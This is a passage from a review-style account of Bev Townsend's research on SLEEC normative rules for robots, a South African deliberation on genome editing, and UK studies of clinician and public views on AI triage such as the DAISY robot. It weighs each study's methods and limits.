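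Townsend is the last of the article's six authors. Its contribution statement credits her with work on the concept, method and first draft, but not on the software, formal analysis or validation. The same six people released an early version under the same title (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti, Calinescu and colleagues, 2023). She is not an author of the group's two papers on the tools, from 2023 and 2024. She probably helped to work out what a rule must be able to express, while the computer scientists built and tested the software.

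She also co-wrote the 2024 satisfiability study with a larger group from York, Toronto and elsewhere. In an experiment with the first version of its tool, eight people wrote 233 rules. Two were engineers, and the others came from medicine, law, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. The tool helped identify 40 problems, about one for every six rules, as Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC*. Participants complained that the tool did not point out typing errors and gave them too much irrelevant information.

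Townsend wrote a related study, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), with 11 others, including Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman. It uses language models to find relationships between a robot's capabilities that people take for granted and leave out of their rules. This could help with problems like the mismatched names in the dressing-robot rules.

The most recent account of the whole method is *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, a tutorial by Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) for the FM 2026 conference on formal methods. Townsend is one of its eight authors, according to the repository listing *Items where authors include "TOWNSEND, BEV"* (2026). The tutorial takes engineers from writing rules to checking a design, again using the dressing robot as the example.

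### Use by other groups

LEGOS-SLEEC, the improved version of the satisfiability tool, comes from a Toronto team that did not include Townsend, though two of its members, Marsso and Chechik, have worked closely with York. Kolyakov and colleagues tested it with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. The four case studies covered care for older people, forest protection, health monitoring and driver attention. Each participant used the old version on two cases and the new version on the other two.

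All four participants worked faster with the new version, and their times for resolving a conflict fell by between 23% and 60%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study had four participants and used different cases for each version. Kolyakov and colleagues attribute part of the gain to autocomplete. The tool was less helpful when the rules allowed a harm that they should have prevented. If it suggested more than four relevant rules, using it was almost the same as reading through the full set.

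Other researchers have connected the rules to existing engineering methods. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, by Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), expresses human values as goals and turns the goals into SLEEC rules for a network of medical sensors worn on the body. *SLEECinFRET*, by Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026) at Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute, brings the rules into an existing tool for writing formal requirements.

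A different Gran Sasso team, with colleagues in Karlsruhe and Bergamo, has moved from checking designs to controlling robots as they run. The team first described the process, using firefighting drones, in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) then describes a fuller version, built for a robot that helps people with diabetes through rehabilitation. A separate layer of software monitors the situation, works out which rules apply and sends the robot instructions. Staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot's main program.

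The team used Townsend's 2022 method to write nine rules. One deals with a patient who stops exercising. The robot normally waits a minute and then shows the next exercise, but if the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In 750 simulated situations with randomly chosen conditions, the software selected the required action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The researchers worked out the correct answers from the rules themselves, so the test measured whether the software followed the rules, not whether the rules were good. To assess the rules, they interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, all from computing-related fields and none of them a patient or clinician. The four disagreed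 about why the robot should withhold a patient's data when there was no consent. Two saw the clause as protecting autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement, and the team adopted the legal reading.

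## What clinicians and the public said

Townsend has also helped run three studies in which clinicians or members of the public answered questions. One was on genome editing in South Africa, and two were on medical AI in the UK.

### The South African deliberation on genome editing

The South African study was a public discussion of germline editing, of the kind Townsend and Shozi had called for. *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing* (Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan, and *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Townsend is the second of five authors on the plan and the last of ten on the results. The last six names on the results paper are in alphabetical order, so her position there does not show how much she contributed.

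The researchers wanted to know what South Africans would think about heritable editing once they had understood and debated it. They advertised on Facebook, and 2,474 people registered, of whom 1,205 were eligible. Candidates then read background material and took an online exam that required a perfect score. Some took it more than 100 times, so the researchers kept only the 70 people who passed within ten attempts. From these they chose 30, partly at random, for variety in race, gender, education, age and religion. One withdrew, and the remaining 29 each received 1,800 rand.

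The group met on Zoom over three evenings. They discussed preventing inherited conditions on the first, immunity to infections on the second and enhancement on the third. They talked in small groups, reported back to the whole meeting, then repeated this in new groups. Trained facilitators stayed neutral and encouraged agreement without forcing it.

Participants voted on 13 proposals one week before the meetings, during them and one week afterwards. Each proposal was that the law should let parents use editing for a particular purpose, provided it was safe and effective. They could answer "always", "subject to certain conditions" or "never".

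| Purpose of the editing | "Always", a week before | "Always", a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a serious inherited disease | 65% | 93% |
| Prevent Down's syndrome | 45% | 79% |
| Prevent deafness or blindness | 66% | 79% |
| Prevent a less serious inherited disease, such as asthma | 24% | 38% |
| Prevent albinism | 21% | 28% |
| Give immunity to tuberculosis | 38% | 59% |
| Give immunity to HIV/AIDS | 41% | 59% |
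| Give immunity to colds or flu | 14% | 24% |

Discussion did not always increase support. Opposition to editing for immunity to Covid-19 rose from 24% to 41%, and a narrow majority still opposed editing against colds and flu. Clear majorities also opposed editing for talent, personality, sexual orientation or appearance.

Participants cared most about how serious the condition was. They weighed better health against unknown risks, such as losing natural immunity, and often mentioned what tuberculosis and HIV cost the public health system. Some argued that editing out albinism would spare a child from stigma, and others that it would make the stigma worse. Most participants would allow this editing only alongside public education. On enhancement, they weighed parents' freedom against human diversity and the child's right to shape their own character.

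This reasoning is the study's most useful result, and an ordinary poll would have missed it. The changes in the votes are less certain. The increases for serious disease, Down's syndrome and tuberculosis were statistically significant individually, but none would remain so after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for testing 13 proposals. The study also had no comparison group. Everyone had passed the exam before the first vote, so the figures do not measure how the reading material affected opinion.

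The promise of safety and effectiveness also removed an objection that many people might raise first, so the votes show what participants would accept from a future technology, not from present methods. To save time, the researchers dropped a planned question about who should pay, but participants raised cost and equal access anyway.

Thaldar and colleagues wrote that they were not generalising the results to a population. Yet they concluded that "considered public opinion in South Africa" supports editing for sufficiently serious conditions, and called for urgent changes to the ethics guidelines. The 29 participants were all under 60 and interested enough to pass an exam, so their views cannot establish what the South African public thinks. By December 2025 nobody had surveyed a nationally representative sample, according to *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*. A plan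 for a larger study, *Public opinion survey on heritable human genome editing in South Africa*, appeared in January 2026.

### Emergency clinicians and the DAISY robot

At York, Townsend consulted people who might one day work with a robot. DAISY, the Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted Triage, is a joint project of the university and the National Health Service (NHS). Triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs care. A patient enters symptoms and uses connected devices to measure temperature, blood pressure and other vital signs. The software applies rules devised by a medical expert and produces a report of possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which a clinician can approve, change or reject. The designers do not intend it for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment.

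For *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (2023), Townsend, Plant and colleagues asked nine NHS emergency practitioners what they thought of the idea. They held the interviews by video in July and August 2022, and each lasted between 45 minutes and an hour. The practitioners had between one month and 22 years of experience in emergency medicine. The interviewers asked about current triage, then described DAISY, which was still a prototype. Some of their questions came from the SLEEC headings.

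Most of the nine welcomed DAISY as an assistant. They expected it to shorten waits, take a basic medical history, prompt earlier tests and pick out very ill patients. They also hoped it could question patients in their own language and report in English. One thought patients might find it easier to tell a robot about domestic abuse, though another expected an automated system to miss subtle signs of abuse or addiction.

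Their main fear was that DAISY would miss what clinicians notice by looking at a patient. Some described people with normal readings who plainly looked ill. They also worried about misdiagnosis, leaks of personal data, legal liability and the loss of human reassurance. A suggested diagnosis might also lead a clinician to look only for signs that fitted it. All nine wanted to be satisfied that the system was safe and accurate before using it, and at least one rejected it outright.

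The researchers also used a language model to label the emotion in each passage of the transcripts, counting positive passages as +1 and negative ones as −1. Passages about DAISY averaged 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the interviews as a whole. This is weak evidence of support for DAISY, because much of the remaining conversation was about current emergency work, which people may describe in negative terms whatever they think of robots.

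The interviewees may also have held back criticism out of politeness. Two of the five authors, Calinescu and the emergency consultant Ol'Tunde Ashaolu, lead the DAISY project, according to York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025), and some interviewees came from the same trust. The study is useful for identifying problems the designers should examine, but nine people are too few to show how common each view is among NHS staff.

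Scarborough Hospital began trying DAISY with patients in early 2025. The trial register entry, ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), lists a target of 100 adults. Each participant spends up to 30 minutes with the robot, answers five questions about the experience and returns to their place in the queue. The trial can therefore capture the reactions of people who have used the system, which the interviews could not. Researchers also compare DAISY's report with the clinician's opinion, but only the clinician's diagnosis affects treatment. A later version of the entry extended the study to March 2026 and listed no results.

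The entry's plain-language summary limits participation to "able-bodied" patients, although the formal criteria include anyone who can operate the system alone or with a carer's help. With Lauren White, Colin Paterson and others, Townsend had already written *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Disabled Young People* (2023), a critical review of how research on autonomous systems includes or excludes disabled young people. According to Reimagining TAS, the website of the wider project, designers imagine disabled young people as users but often leave them out of the design work. Young people in the project suggested that a robot helping someone dress might need to go more slowly and pause. This is relevant to the York group's dressing robot, whose rules contain deadlines of a minute or two.

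### *Cautious optimism* and sociotechnical harm

*Cautious optimism*, the larger of Townsend's two UK studies, came from her BRAID fellowship with Microsoft Research. It covers what people expect of medical AI and what sociotechnical harm they think it could cause. Such harm can come from a malfunction or from how a system and the people around it interact, even when the system works as designed.

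For example, a triage robot might fail to understand a patient's accent. It could then record the wrong symptom and give the patient too low a priority, or the patient could give up and leave. The robot might have passed every technical test if nobody had tested it with that accent. The version of DAISY in the hospital trial avoids this problem because patients use a silent touchscreen. But the screen is in English, so people who cannot read English would need help.

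Townsend and colleagues gathered the views of 20 people in the UK in late 2024 through interviews or, if participants preferred, long questionnaires. They sought a varied group, including people at high risk of unequal treatment. Half were women, ages ranged from the twenties to over 80, and six reported low technical ability. Seventeen placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group, including seven with a disability or health condition. The researchers described DAISY as a thought experiment and asked participants to consider the effects of medical AI on themselves, their families and their communities.

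Four of the 20 participants did not trust medical AI, and 11 trusted it with reservations or only in some circumstances. All 20 named at least three possible harms. Fifteen named unequal access, 11 named bias and 11 inaccuracy.

Participants expected medical AI to exclude people who were poor, older, disabled, less comfortable with technology or less fluent in English. An identical twin, whose face could unlock his brother's phone, feared that a medical system might open the wrong person's records. Others feared that biased training data would lead to worse care for women, ethnic minorities or people with unusual combinations of illnesses.

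Several participants said doctors had not believed them because of their age or sex, or had dismissed their anxiety, and they feared a machine would do the same. Townsend and colleagues call this epistemic injustice, which means unfairly giving a person's account less weight because of who they are or how they speak. One woman thought AI could reduce the problem, provided developers did not build human prejudice into it.

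Participants also feared isolation, false empathy, leaks of personal data and too much reliance on machines. They disagreed about how much human contact they needed. One found it hard to speak about past trauma and doubted that a robot could understand abuse, while two others thought a machine might judge them less than a doctor would. Participants wanted to know when they were dealing with AI, and many wanted explanations of its decisions. One did not want to learn of a cancer diagnosis from an AI-generated report without human support.

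These accounts show how ordinary features of a system could hurt particular people, and a small, varied sample is well suited to finding such cases. The counts are less informative. Every participant listed harms, but the researchers had asked them to. The researchers also guided the discussion with issues chosen in advance and drew heavily on existing theory when forming their themes. Participants might not have raised epistemic injustice, for instance, in an open conversation about hospital care. They had also only heard the system described, so experience with it might remove some of their fears or create new ones.

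### Responsibility and regulation

Many participants thought that manufacturers, developers, health services and regulators should share responsibility for harm. One insisted that users should never be accountable. Seventeen thought regulation was necessary, and 18 wanted regulatory policy to address sociotechnical harm.

Townsend and colleagues conclude that participants placed responsibility mainly with regulators. The figures are stronger evidence that participants wanted regulation, since a person can want strict rules and still hold the manufacturer mainly responsible. Most participants trusted regulators, though often with conditions. One doubted that regulators could keep up with the technology.

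Eighteen participants cared whether medical AI respected their values and culture, but some asked whose values it should follow. The York group's method for writing rules has the same problem. One participant suggested a summary page where patients could check and confirm their answers. This could help patients the system had misunderstood, even before anyone settles whose values it should follow.

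In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Townsend and colleagues argue that approval focuses on clinical safety and performance. Privacy, consumer and negligence law cover some other harms, but no single framework requires developers to look for sociotechnical harm throughout a system's life.

They recommend shared guidelines, impact assessments centred on harm, mandatory audits, duties to disclose information and criteria for choosing training and test data. Systems should be evaluated before and after they enter use, with stricter measures where the risk is greater. Developers could start by adding sociotechnical harms to the checks they already make under international risk-management standards for medical devices. For a triage robot, this might mean testing whether it understands different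 accents and then monitoring which patients abandon it.

The participants' concerns are a reason to consider these measures, but the study did not test whether any would work or what they would cost. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are still abstract and that further work must connect them to particular regulations. As of March 2026, a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare was considering how the UK's framework should change.

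### Comparison with a national survey

*Cautious optimism* concludes that "the UK public" is cautiously optimistic, but a sample of 20 deliberately selected people cannot show that. *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), from the UK charity the Health Foundation, is a better guide to how common such views are. The charity surveyed 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff between July and October 2025. The public sample matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic group.

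The survey also found support mixed with caution. Among the public, 54% supported using AI in patient care and 33% did not, while 38% expected it to improve the quality of care and 19% expected it to make care worse. 71% chose strict rules over encouraging UK companies to develop AI, and 70% chose a human check over faster test results. Support for AI in patient care was higher among NHS staff, at 80%, which fits the generally positive response of the nine emergency clinicians.

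The two studies differ more on explanations and gender. Many of Townsend's participants wanted to know how a system had reached its decision, but the survey's respondents split evenly when they had to choose between explanations and accuracy. People may want explanations but be unwilling to give up accuracy for them. Townsend and colleagues found cautious trust among both men and women, whereas the survey found women less positive than men. Townsend's study had twenty participants, too few to detect a difference of that size reliably.

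Townsend's participants often worried that older people would struggle with medical AI, yet the survey found people aged 16 to 24 less positive than other age groups. Both could be true, since older people may welcome a system they find hard to use. The survey's results for poorer people were closer to the participants' fears about access. In the lowest socioeconomic group, which includes casual workers and people dependent on state benefits, 22% expected AI to improve care and 28% expected it to make care worse.

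The Health Foundation reported no figures on whether people expect AI to misunderstand their accent or disbelieve their symptoms. A larger survey could ask about those harms using questions drawn from *Cautious optimism*.
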